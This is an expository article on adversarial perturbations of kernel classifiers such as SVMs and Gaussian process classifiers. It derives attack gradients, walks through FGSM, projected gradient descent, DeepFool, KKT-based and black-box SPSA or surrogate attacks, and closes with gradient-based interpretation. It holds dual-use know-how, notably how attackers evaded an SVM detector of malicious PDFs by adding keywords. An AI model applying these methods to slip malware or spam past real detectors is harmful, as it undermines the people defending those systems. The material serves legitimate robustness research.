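# Adversarial perturbations of kernel methods and what they reveal about the learned function

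## What is a kernel machine, and what is an adversarial perturbation of one?

A kernel machine is a model that classifies a new input by comparing it with stored training examples. It computes a similarity score for each example, and the sign of the weighted sum of these scores decides between two classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make the model misclassify it. The change might be a few grey levels in an image's pixels, or a misspelled word in a spam email. The best-known kernel machine is the support vector machine. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) counts it among the most popular classifiers for detecting malware, network intrusions and spam, where attackers have a motive to evade detection.

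### Similarity to stored examples

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, begin their survey with a classifier that needs hardly any fitting. Take training examples x₁, …, xₙ with labels +1 or −1, and a function k(x, z) that scores how alike two inputs are. For a new input x, compute its average similarity to the positive examples, subtract its average similarity to the negative ones, and add a constant. Predict +1 if the result is positive. Every positive example here has the same weight, and so does every negative one. The general kernel machine lets the weights vary:

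f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ) + b

The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class, and training determines the coefficients aᵢ and the offset b. With more than two classes, each class has its own coefficients, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

A kernel is a similarity score k for which some map Φ turns inputs into vectors so that k(x, z) equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(z), the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The space of these vectors is the feature space. For inputs with two coordinates, (u, v) and (s, t), the function (us + vt)² is a kernel because it equals the inner product of (u², uv, vu, v²) and (s², st, ts, t²). A flat boundary in those four coordinates is a curve, such as an ellipse, in the original two. The formula for f uses only k, so there is no need to compute Φ. Using k in place of inner products of Φ is called the "kernel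 trick", and it is indispensable when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

The Gram matrix is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Hofmann and colleagues show that the first definition of a kernel is equivalent to a second one, which uses the Gram matrix. Under this definition, a symmetric function k is a kernel exactly when, for every finite set of inputs and every choice of numbers cᵢ, the sum of all terms cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ is at least zero.

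That condition also allows the kernel sum to have a size. Each kernel has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains all such sums and their limits. Leaving the offset b aside, the squared RKHS norm of f is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If f has a small norm, it cannot take very different values at two inputs whose feature vectors are close together. Hofmann and colleagues also describe this limit in terms of frequencies, for kernels that depend only on x − z. Frequencies that are weak in the kernel add most to the norm of f. For the Gaussian kernel, defined below, these are the high frequencies, so rapid changes in f increase its norm the most.

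If a function in the RKHS minimises a loss on the training data plus a penalty that strictly increases with its RKHS norm, then by the representer theorem it is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the n training points. Training therefore only requires finding n weights, even when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional.

### Four kernels and the precision

Four kernels account for most of what follows:

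- Linear: k(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩, the plain inner product. The feature space is the input space and f is a linear function.
- Polynomial: k(x, z) = (⟨x, z⟩ + c)ᵖ, with p a positive whole number and c ≥ 0. For c > 0 the features are all products of up to p input coordinates.
- Gaussian: k(x, z) = exp(−g‖x − z‖²), where ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance.
- Laplacian: k(x, z) = exp(−g‖x − z‖), with the distance itself in place of its square.

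The number g is the precision. Many authors write a length scale σ instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines g as 1/(2σ²) for the Gaussian kernel and 1/σ for the Laplacian, so a large precision means a short length scale. The table gives the similarity of two inputs at three distances.

| Kernel | g | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
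| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.939 | 0.779 | 0.368 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.779 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| Gaussian | 4 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
| Laplacian | 0.25 | 0.882 | 0.779 | 0.607 |
| Laplacian | 1 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| Laplacian | 4 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

For the Gaussian kernel, quadrupling g has the same effect as doubling every distance. At g = 4, a training example two units away contributes almost nothing to the sum unless its coefficient is very large, while at g = 0.25 it contributes more than a third of its full weight.

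At equal g, the two kernels have the same value at distance 1. The Laplacian is lower than the Gaussian between 0 and 1 and higher beyond 1. It falls faster at first because it has a sharp peak at zero, where the Gaussian is rounded. With g = 1, moving 0.1 away from a training example lowers the Gaussian similarity by 1 per cent and the Laplacian similarity by nearly 10 per cent. Adversarial perturbations are small steps, so the shape of the kernel near zero matters, but it does not alone determine which machine is easier to fool, because the coefficients also change with the kernel.

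### Four ways to fit the coefficients

The common types of kernel classifier differ in the loss they minimise and in what their output means. The true label y is +1 or −1, so y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right.

The support vector machine (SVM) minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), and outputs only which side of the boundary an input falls on. Training examples with y·f(x) above 1 get a coefficient of exactly zero, so the sum that defines f includes only the remaining examples, which are called support vectors.

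Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared loss, (y − f(x))², and outputs a real number whose sign gives the class. Its coefficients a solve the linear system (K + λI)a = y, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of training labels.

Kernel logistic regression minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), and estimates the probability of the positive class as 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))). Zhu and Hastie, in *Kernel Logistic Regression and the Import Vector Machine*, point out that this loss makes all the coefficients non-zero, so the model loses the short list of support vectors.

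The Gaussian process classifier starts from a probability distribution over functions, with the kernel as its covariance, and updates it on the labels through a likelihood, which plays the role of the loss. It squashes each function's value into the range from 0 to 1 and averages over the functions that remain plausible, so its output is a probability that includes the uncertainty about f. This average has no closed form. *Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Signal Processing* (2013) names two standard approximations, the Laplace method and expectation propagation, which both replace the exact distribution with a Gaussian. The equations then have the same form as in Gaussian process regression, according to *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021). *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018) notes that the mean prediction in that regression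 is identical to the kernel ridge estimate, so the classifier's approximate mean for f is also a weighted sum of kernels.

The losses differ most on examples that the model gets right by a wide margin. At y·f(x) = 2, the hinge loss is 0, the logistic loss is 0.13 and the squared loss is 1. Kernel ridge regression uses the squared loss, so it pulls outputs back towards ±1 even when they have the correct sign and a magnitude above 1.

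None of these losses involves a perturbed input, and the choice of g usually doesn't either, so any robustness a machine fitted this way has is a by-product. For kernel ridge regression, for example, Yadav and colleagues tried length scales from 0.05 to 6, which for the Gaussian kernel means precisions from 200 down to about 0.014, and kept the model with the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation data.

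### Perturbations, norms and budgets

A vector δ of size at most ε is an adversarial perturbation of the input x if the model predicts a different class for x + δ than for x. The perturbed input must also be valid. In an image, for example, no pixel can be brighter than white.

The literature mostly uses two measures of a perturbation's size. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. A budget has to specify its norm, because two perturbations of equal size in one norm can differ greatly in the other. For example, shifting every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image by 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget that Yadav and colleagues use, gives an l-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an l2 norm of about 0.88. Changing a single pixel by 0.88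 gives the same l2 norm but an l-infinity norm 28 times as large.

Both norms are stand-ins for the requirement that the input's true class stay the same, which is harder to write down. They work tolerably well for images. In a table of personal data, however, some columns hold only whole numbers or categories and certain combinations cannot occur, so a small perturbation may produce an impossible record. For their tabular tests, Yadav and colleagues therefore used an attack that searches only for records satisfying such constraints.

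The attacker can change Φ(x) only by changing x. Some of the theory of robust SVMs instead bounds perturbations in the feature space, but with a nonlinear kernel, most vectors near Φ(x) are not the image of any input. Yadav and colleagues consider the resulting protection often over-conservative because it also guards against changes that no attacker can make.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack flips 30 of those, its clean accuracy is 90 per cent and its robust accuracy is 60 per cent. Robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, because an image that the model misclassifies from the start counts against both. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of inputs that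 the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, because a stronger attack than those tried might flip more inputs.

An attack's strength depends partly on what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the model, which for a kernel machine means the kernel, the coefficients and every training example with a non-zero coefficient. The attacker can use these to calculate the direction in input space that changes f fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and has to estimate that direction from them.

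Adversarial perturbations are applied at test time, after training has ended. Security researchers call this evasion and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker contaminates the training data so that the model learns the wrong function. Biggio and colleagues demonstrate both against SVMs. They illustrate evasion with a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap", which changes the message but not the filter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy (NIST, 2025) also separates evasion from poisoning, and divides evasion into white-box and black-box attacks. Poisoning raises different questions, about how a fitted function depends on its data. The perturbations in the following sections all leave the fitted function unchanged.

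### Why the kernel case is instructive

A kernel machine is linear in its coefficients and, unless the kernel is linear, nonlinear in its input. Because of the linearity in the coefficients, kernel ridge regression has exactly one solution once the kernel and penalty are fixed, and the SVM is a quadratic program that standard solvers handle efficiently. Retraining on the same data with the same settings gives the same function, so a perturbation that fools it cannot be blamed on an unlucky random initialization, as it might be with a neural network.

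Yadav and colleagues note that the search for the worst perturbation δ is generally not a convex problem unless f is linear in x. A search that moves uphill step by step can stop at a local maximum, so its failure to find an adversarial perturbation does not prove that none exists. Neural networks, which kernel machines approximate in certain regimes, present the same difficulty.

They also permit an exact piece of bookkeeping. Subtract the output before the perturbation from the output after it, and the offset cancels:

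f(x + δ) − f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ[k(x + δ, xᵢ) − k(x, xᵢ)]

Each term belongs to one training example, and the terms sum exactly to the total change. An analyst can therefore list the training examples that contributed to moving an input across the boundary, including both those it moved towards and those it moved away from. For an SVM, only support vectors can appear on this list. A neural network stores no training examples and does not directly provide such a sum. A large term means that the perturbation changed the input's similarity to an example with a sizeable coefficient. It does not measure the effect of removing that example from the training set, because training without it would also change the other coefficients.

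## How is an adversarial perturbation of a kernel machine computed?

An attacker can limit the size of the perturbation and push the output as far as possible within that limit, or search for the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction. Both approaches depend on how f responds to small changes in the input, which the gradient of f with respect to the input describes. For a kernel machine, this gradient has an explicit formula that a white-box attacker can evaluate exactly.

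### The gradient as a weighted sum

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope of f along each input coordinate. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. Since f is a weighted sum of kernels plus a constant, its gradient is the same weighted sum of kernel gradients:

∇f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ)

Here ∇k(x, xᵢ) is the gradient with respect to x, with the training example xᵢ held fixed. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used this formula to attack SVMs and gave the kernel gradients in the first three rows of the table. The fourth follows from the chain rule.

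| Kernel | k(x, xᵢ) | ∇k(x, xᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ⟨x, xᵢ⟩ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + c)ᵖ | p(⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ |
| Gaussian | exp(−g‖x − xᵢ‖²) | −2g k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ) |
| Laplacian | exp(−g‖x − xᵢ‖) | −g k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)/‖x − xᵢ‖ |

With the linear kernel, the gradient is the same at every x. With the polynomial kernel, each training example contributes itself multiplied by a factor that depends on x. With the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, each contribution lies along the line between x and the training example. If the example has a positive coefficient, moving x towards it raises its term in f.

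The two kernels differ in how a training example's contribution to the gradient depends on its distance from x. With the Gaussian kernel, very close examples contribute little because the kernel is flat at its peak, and very distant ones also contribute little. The contribution is largest at a distance of 1/√(2g), which is 1 for g = 0.5. With the Laplacian kernel, the contribution is largest when x is right beside the training example and decreases with distance.

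The Laplacian has no gradient at the training example itself. It has a sharp peak there and falls at the rate g in every direction, so no single vector describes its slope, and the formula in the table divides zero by zero. The other terms in the sum still have gradients. Biggio and colleagues suggest using a subgradient, a substitute slope vector, at such points. Setting the undefined term to zero is one such choice. Test inputs rarely coincide with a training example, but the problem occurs at the first step of an attack that starts from a training image.

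Some authors define the Laplacian kernel using the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. The last factor in the table then becomes the vector of signs of x − xᵢ. Biggio and colleagues print x − xᵢ instead of its signs in the corresponding formula, so the formula needs correcting before it is used in code.

A machine with two training examples in the plane makes the formula concrete. Give the example a = (0, 0) the coefficient +1 and b = (2, 0) the coefficient −1, set the offset to zero, and use the Gaussian kernel with g = 0.5:

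f(x) = exp(−0.5‖x − a‖²) − exp(−0.5‖x − b‖²)

The machine predicts the positive class for inputs closer to a than to b. If x₁ and x₂ now denote the two coordinates of x, the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1.

Take x = (0.5, 0.5). Its similarity to a is 0.779 and its similarity to b is 0.287, so f(x) = 0.492 and the prediction is positive. The example a contributes (−0.389, −0.389) to the gradient and b contributes (−0.430, 0.143), which gives

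∇f(x) = (−0.819, −0.246)

An attacker who wants to lower f moves against the gradient and increases both coordinates. Increasing the first takes x towards the boundary. Increasing the second does not, since the boundary is vertical. The reason why the gradient still has a second component becomes visible when f is written as a product:

f(x) = exp(−0.5x₂²) · [exp(−0.5x₁²) − exp(−0.5(x₁ − 2)²)]

The factor in front is always positive, so the sign of f is the sign of the bracket, which depends on x₁ but not x₂. As x₂ increases from 0.5, the input moves away from both training examples and both similarities shrink in the same proportion, so their difference shrinks without changing sign. Changing x₂ therefore never changes the class, which depends only on the sign of f. The gradient can still have a nonzero second component because it measures changes in the value of f. In this example that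 component equals −x₂f(x), so it is zero on the boundary, where f is zero.

### The strongest perturbation within a budget

For a short step δ, the change in f is approximately ⟨∇f(x), δ⟩. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, every coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of what the others do. The largest decrease in this approximation therefore comes from moving each coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its slope. For an input that the model classifies as positive, the perturbed input is

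x′ = x − ε · sign(∇f(x))

For a negative input, the minus sign becomes a plus. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this one-step attack for neural networks as the fast gradient sign method, based on the hypothesis that such networks behave almost linearly. A Gaussian kernel machine behaves this way only over distances much shorter than its length scale, so a single step is less reliable when g is large.

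The original method uses the gradient of the training loss rather than the gradient of f. For a two-class kernel machine, the loss gradient is the gradient of f multiplied by a number, and the attack ignores the number's size, so the choice of gradient matters only if the number is zero. The hinge loss, for example, is flat wherever y·f(x) exceeds 1. An attack that uses an SVM's training loss would not change such an input, but an attack that uses f still can.

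In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker also clips coordinates that leave the valid range and, after a success, can try smaller values of ε along the same direction. This search may still miss the smallest perturbation because the direction never changes. In the running example, the sign attack moves x by (ε, ε) and succeeds once ε exceeds 0.5. No perturbation with a smaller l-infinity norm would succeed. Moving the second coordinate does not change the l-infinity norm, but it raises the l2 norm from 0.5 to 0.707.

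Projected gradient descent replaces the single step with many short ones:

1. Start at the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a short step against it. For an l2 budget, step along the gradient itself, scaled to the chosen step length. For an l-infinity budget, step along its signs.
3. If the total perturbation exceeds the budget, project it back. For l2, this means shrinking it to length ε. For l-infinity, it means clipping the change in each coordinate to between −ε and ε. Clip the result to the valid range as well.
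4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until f stops falling.

Biggio and colleagues used a version of this procedure against SVMs to minimise f. They kept lowering f after the input had crossed the boundary, because a defender could undo a narrow crossing by slightly shifting the threshold. For image networks, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) repeated the sign attack in small steps and clipped the image after each one. Yadav and colleagues attacked their kernel machines with 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget. They also ran AutoPGD, a variant that adapts the step size during the search, and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies.

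In the running example, with an l2 budget of 0.51, a single step of that length against the gradient ends at (0.988, 0.647), just short of the boundary. But ten steps of 0.051 end at (1.002, 0.581), just beyond it, with a total perturbation of length 0.508. The second component of the gradient shrinks as f falls, so the path bends towards the horizontal and uses the budget more efficiently.

The method needs a gradient that points toward the boundary. At g = 50, the gradient at the same starting point would have a length of only about 10⁻⁹. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) also shows a case where gradient steps on a Gaussian SVM with high precision lead away from the boundary.

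### The smallest perturbation that succeeds

The linear approximation also gives an estimate of how far away the boundary is. Set f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), δ⟩ to zero and take the shortest δ that solves the equation:

δ = −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

The estimated perturbation δ has length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, the size of the output divided by the steepest slope at x. For a linear f, the estimate is exact, and δ is the perpendicular from x to the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this estimate into an iterative attack on neural networks. The attack linearises the model again after each step and stops when the predicted class changes.

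With more than two classes, DeepFool has to choose which boundary to step towards. For each other class, it divides the gap between the current class's output and that class's output by the length of the gap's gradient, then steps towards the class with the smallest ratio. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes out this rule. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls DeepFool a heuristic for neural networks, with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation. The same is true for a nonlinear kernel machine.

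At the running example's starting point, the estimate is 0.492/0.855 = 0.576, while the true distance is 0.5. Part of the error arises because a straight line against the gradient is tilted away from the shortest path, so it reaches the boundary after 0.522. The rest arises because the slope averages 0.943 along that line, compared with 0.855 at its start, so f reaches zero sooner than the estimate predicts.

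The estimate can also be too small. For the l-infinity norm, the corresponding formula divides |f(x)| by the sum of the absolute slopes, which gives 0.492/1.065 = 0.462, but the true l-infinity distance is again 0.5. Without information about how much the gradient varies, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Bisection runs the attack at each budget it tests instead of extrapolating. It starts with a budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds, tries the budget halfway between them, and keeps the half of the interval in which the outcome changes. Suppose projected gradient descent fails at 0.4 and succeeds at 0.7 in the running example. Trying 0.55, 0.475, 0.5125 and 0.494 narrows the interval to between 0.494 and 0.5125. Yadav and colleagues used bisection with AutoPGD to estimate the smallest successful l-infinity budget for individual test images.

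The upper end of the interval is the size of a perturbation that works, but the lower end is only a size at which the search failed to find one, so the boundary may be closer than the lower end.

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, start from the definition of the smallest perturbation. For an input x that the SVM classifies as positive, they minimise ‖r‖² over all perturbations r that satisfy f(x + r) ≤ −m. The small positive number m ensures that the perturbed input is beyond the boundary, not just on it.

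They then apply the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints. These introduce a multiplier μ ≥ 0 that can be positive only if the constraint holds with equality, and they require 2r + μ∇f(x + r) = 0. If μ were zero, r would be zero as well, which is impossible because the unperturbed input violates the constraint. So μ is positive, and the conditions reduce to

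2r + μ∇f(x + r) = 0

f(x + r) + m = 0

For an input with d coordinates, this is a system of d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, which are the d coordinates of r and μ. Su and Li replace μ with |μ| to avoid a separate sign condition. They then pass the system to MATLAB's general equation solver.

These equations use the gradient at the perturbed input, so r must meet the curve f = −m at a right angle, whatever the gradient at the starting point. With m close to zero, the solution in the running example is r = (0.5, 0). The gradient at the end point (1, 0.5) is (−1.07, 0), so μ = 0.93 satisfies the first equation and the second coordinate does not change.

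The methods give the following perturbations of x = (0.5, 0.5). Those that end exactly on the boundary must be made very slightly larger to change the class.

| Method | Perturbation | l2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Sign attack with the smallest sufficient ε | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 |
| One step of the estimated length | (0.551, 0.166) | 0.576 |
| Bisection along the initial gradient direction | (0.5, 0.150) | 0.522 |
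| Projected gradient descent with budget 0.51 | (0.502, 0.081) | 0.508 |
| KKT equations | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

Su and Li tested the method on 366 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels, and on 4,038 CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and trucks, with a Gaussian kernel. When m was about 10⁻⁵ or larger, the perturbations flipped every prediction. Some smaller values of m flipped fewer, probably because the solver's numerical error exceeded the margin.

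A perturbation that flips the prediction may not be the smallest one that does. Su and Li point out that the problem may be nonconvex. The smallest perturbation satisfies the KKT conditions, but larger ones may too, and the solver returns only one solution. For the linear kernel, their result matched the perturbation given by an exact formula. For nonlinear kernels, they call their perturbations the smallest, but the success rate they report does not measure size. Their formulation also leaves out the valid pixel range, so a solution may need to be clipped to that range and may then no longer flip the prediction.

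Some perturbation provably always satisfies the constraint if m is small enough, because x can be moved all the way to a correctly classified training example of the other class. The distance to the nearest such example is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation, though often a loose one. In the running example, this limit is 1.58, more than three times the true distance.

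### Attacks without the gradient

A black-box attacker cannot evaluate the kernel formula, but can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Changing one coordinate at a time up and down would take 1,568 queries for a single gradient of a 784-pixel image. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all coordinates at once. Yadav and colleagues describe the version they used. It draws a random vector Δ whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, queries the model at x + αΔ and x − αΔ for a small α, and computes

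ĝ = [L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)]/(2α) · Δ

where L is the loss. Each estimate takes two queries, whatever the number of coordinates. The attacker averages several of them and uses the result in place of the gradient in the steps above.

The running example, with f in place of L, shows why averaging works. For Δ = (1, 1), the fraction is approximately −0.819 − 0.246 = −1.065, so the estimate is (−1.065, −1.065). For Δ = (1, −1), the fraction is approximately −0.573, so the estimate is (−0.573, 0.573). Neither estimate is close to the gradient, but their average, (−0.819, −0.246), is. The slopes of the other coordinates add errors to each component of an estimate, and these errors cancel over many random sign patterns. With hundreds of coordinates, each component contains many more of these errors, so averaging a small number of draws gives a noisy direction.

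This noise can make the attack much weaker. Yadav and colleagues' Laplacian SVM classified 90.0 per cent of FashionMNIST test images correctly without an attack. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, SPSA reduced this to 82.9 per cent and projected gradient descent to 69.1 per cent. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy at the larger budget of 40/255 was 69.2 per cent under SPSA and 11.4 per cent under projected gradient descent. Testing these machines with SPSA alone would have greatly overstated their robustness.

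SPSA also requires a numerical output. If the model returns only a class label, both queries usually return the same label, so the difference is zero. An attacker who sees only labels can train a surrogate, a substitute model whose gradient is available, find perturbations that fool it, and apply them to the target.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on a detector of malicious PDF files. Their attacker knows the detector's features and model type, but has neither the fitted model nor its training data. The attacker collects files from a similar source, submits them to the detector, trains a surrogate on the labels it returns, and computes the surrogate's gradient. The detectors were trained on 500 files and the surrogates on only 100, but attacks through the surrogates were only slightly less successful than attacks with full knowledge of the detector. Surrogates trained on the files' true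 labels, which require no queries, worked about equally well because the detectors misclassified hardly any of those files.

A surrogate is least reliable far from its training data, where no examples constrain it to match the target, and gradient descent may move into those regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack that rewards similarity to known legitimate files. This term requires extra modifications, and with the linear SVM it made evasion less likely at a given number of changes. With one of the Gaussian SVMs, however, it made evasion more likely, even for an attacker with full knowledge, because gradient descent on f alone sometimes stopped at points still classified as malicious.

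A kernel machine can itself serve as the substitute. For example, an attacker can compute perturbations against a neural network from the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network trained in small steps.

### Perturbations that must produce a valid input

For images, clipping each pixel to its range is enough to keep the input valid. Attacks on the PDF detector must follow stricter rules. Each of the detector's features counts how often a particular keyword occurs in the file. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues only allowed the counts to increase. They measured the perturbation in the l1 norm, which here equals the number of added keywords.

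The counts must also remain whole numbers, but a gradient step may change a keyword count by 0.3. In such cases, Biggio and colleagues consider the valid inputs next to the current one and choose the move that best matches the downhill direction, provided that it lowers the objective. For keyword counts, this usually means changing the count with the steepest slope among those that may change.

With a linear SVM, the slopes are the same at every step, so the attack keeps adding the keyword whose weight most helps evasion until its count reaches the cap, which was 100 in the PDF experiment. It then moves on to the next keyword. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the linear detector at a threshold that flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate files.

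Such a search produces a list of counts, but the attacker needs a working file with those counts. Keyword counts are easy to match because the attacker can insert the missing objects. Other features, such as the frequencies of short character sequences, overlap, so it is hard to construct a file with prescribed values. Biggio and colleagues suggest modifying the file itself at each step, keeping its features as close as possible to the values given by the gradient step.

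For tabular data, Yadav and colleagues used the Cost-aware Feasible Attack (CaFA), which keeps the perturbed records valid in three stages:

1. It collects the rules that valid records obey. Some concern a single column, such as its type and range. Others are denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values across a pair of records. A rule might say, for instance, that two people with the same postcode cannot live in different cities. Because such rules are hard to write down by hand, the attack extracts them from the data.
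2. It perturbs the record with a version of projected gradient descent that treats each column according to its type.
3. It checks the result with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. If the record breaks a rule, the attack frees some of its columns and looks for values that satisfy all the rules.

The third stage can move the record back across the boundary, so the attacker must run the model again on the repaired record to check whether the attack worked.

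## What does a perturbation show about the input features a kernel classifier uses?

Researchers used input gradients to interpret kernel machines before they used them to attack these models. In medicine and chemistry, an analyst may train a classifier mainly to learn how two groups differ, but a fitted kernel machine stores that difference only as coefficients on training examples. The analyst can inspect the difference by finding a small change to an input that moves the output, such as displacing a point on an organ or adding a chemical group.

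### The discriminative direction

In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, Golland (2001) looked for a small change to an input that moves the classifier's output toward the other class while changing as little else about the input as possible.

In the feature space, f is linear. It equals ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b, where w is the sum of the vectors aᵢΦ(xᵢ), and the length of w is the RKHS norm of f. Moving Φ(x) along w changes the output, and moving it at right angles to w does not. The ideal change would move Φ(x) exactly along w, but there may be no input with the required feature vector. Golland therefore chose the step δ whose effect in the feature space strays least from w. For a short step, the squared stray movement is

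E(δ) = ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² − ⟨∇f(x), δ⟩²/‖w‖²

The first term is the total squared movement of the feature vector, and the second is the part of that total along w. The discriminative direction gives the smallest E among all steps of the same short length, with its sign chosen so that the input moves towards the other class.

With the Gaussian kernel, the first term is approximately 2g‖δ‖² in every direction, so the step with the least stray movement is the one with the steepest slope, and the discriminative direction is the gradient. The discriminative direction is also the gradient for the linear kernel, where the stray movement is zero. With polynomial kernels of degree two or more, the first term can depend on the direction of the step. For example, with the kernel (⟨x, z⟩ + 1)², a step from (1, 0) along the first coordinate moves the feature vector 1.22 times as far as an equal step along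 the second. The steepest direction may then cause more stray movement than another one, so Golland has to solve an eigenvector problem at each input.

In the running example, ‖w‖² is 1.729. At x = (0.5, 0.5), 42 per cent of the squared movement from a short step along the gradient is along w. For a horizontal step, the share is 39 per cent, although the class depends only on the horizontal coordinate. The gradient scores higher on Golland's criterion because the criterion counts every change in f as relevant, including changes that cannot affect the class.

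Golland developed the method for studies of anatomy. In one study, the inputs were the positions of surface points on the right hippocampus, taken from brain scans of schizophrenia patients and matched controls. After training a Gaussian SVM to separate the groups, she coloured the surface of individual hippocampi by how far the discriminative direction moved each point inwards or outwards. The main deformation was in the bulbous head of the hippocampus, in opposite directions for a patient and a control. The next four support vectors in each group gave almost the same picture. The paper reports no test accuracy for this classifier, so it is unclear how well the difference it detected would separate new patients from new controls.

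A synthetic test in the same paper gives one way to check whether the data determine such a direction. Golland trained a linear, a quadratic and a Gaussian classifier on the same points in the plane. Where there were enough points to fix the boundary, the three classifiers agreed on the direction. Elsewhere the boundary depended on the choice of kernel, and the directions differed. If the direction changes with the kernel, the data probably do not determine it.

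### Gradients of a predicted probability

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the predicted probability of the positive class with respect to the input features. A positive entry means that a small increase in that feature raises the probability. The absolute value of an entry measures how strongly the probability responds to a small change in the feature.

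For a Gaussian process classifier, this gradient includes the model's uncertainty. Let m(x) be the mean prediction for f at x and v(x) its variance. With the probit likelihood that the authors used, the explanation is

∇p(x) = c · [∇m(x) − m(x)∇v(x)/(2(1 + v(x)))]

where c is a positive number that depends on x. The first term is the gradient of a weighted sum of kernels, as in the previous section. The second arises because the variance usually grows as x moves away from the training data, which pulls the probability towards one half. An input feature can therefore appear in the explanation because it makes the input unusual, even if it barely affects the mean. On the boundary m(x) is zero, and only the first term remains.

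Baehrens and colleagues tested these explanations on a problem where chemists already knew part of the answer. They trained a Gaussian process classifier with a Gaussian kernel to predict whether a compound causes DNA mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as input features. They used 2,000 compounds for training and 4,512 for testing. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 84 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect ranking.

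They then ranked the 142 substructures by their average slope over the test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The exception, at rank 81, was rare in the data. The five substructures known to counteract the harmful ones had a mean rank of 138. The model had received only the counts and the test results, so this agreement is good evidence that its gradients reflected real chemistry.

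Individual gradients showed an exception for steroids that was hidden in the average. Epoxides, substructures that generally cause mutations, had slopes just below zero in almost all the steroids, but positive slopes in almost all the other compounds that contained them. Chemists had already established that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides.

An SVM does not output a probability, and the gradient of its decision function f can be a poor substitute for a probability's gradient. With a Gaussian kernel, the weighted sum in f approaches zero far from the data, so its gradient there can point away from the class the analyst wants to reach. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a second classifier, a Parzen window, to the SVM's predicted labels. It estimates the probability of a class at x from the share of nearby examples with that label.

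This method was tested on an SVM trained on 47 handwritten twos and 53 eights. The Parzen window used to approximate the SVM disagreed with it on 2 per cent of the test images. Moving along the explanation vector added the strokes that some of the twos lacked and turned them into eights. Other digits never reached the opposite class, perhaps because they lay deep inside their own. The method gives the same explanation for two classifiers that assign the same labels, even if their functions have different slopes, so the explanation describes the labelling rather than the learned function f.

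### A handwritten 3 classified as a 7

Biggio and colleagues based their 2013 evasion attack on Golland's discriminative direction. Golland considered one infinitesimal step that makes little irrelevant change to the input, while the attack takes many steps along the gradient and limits only their total size. With a linear or Gaussian kernel, the attack's first step, before any limits on the input apply, follows the discriminative direction.

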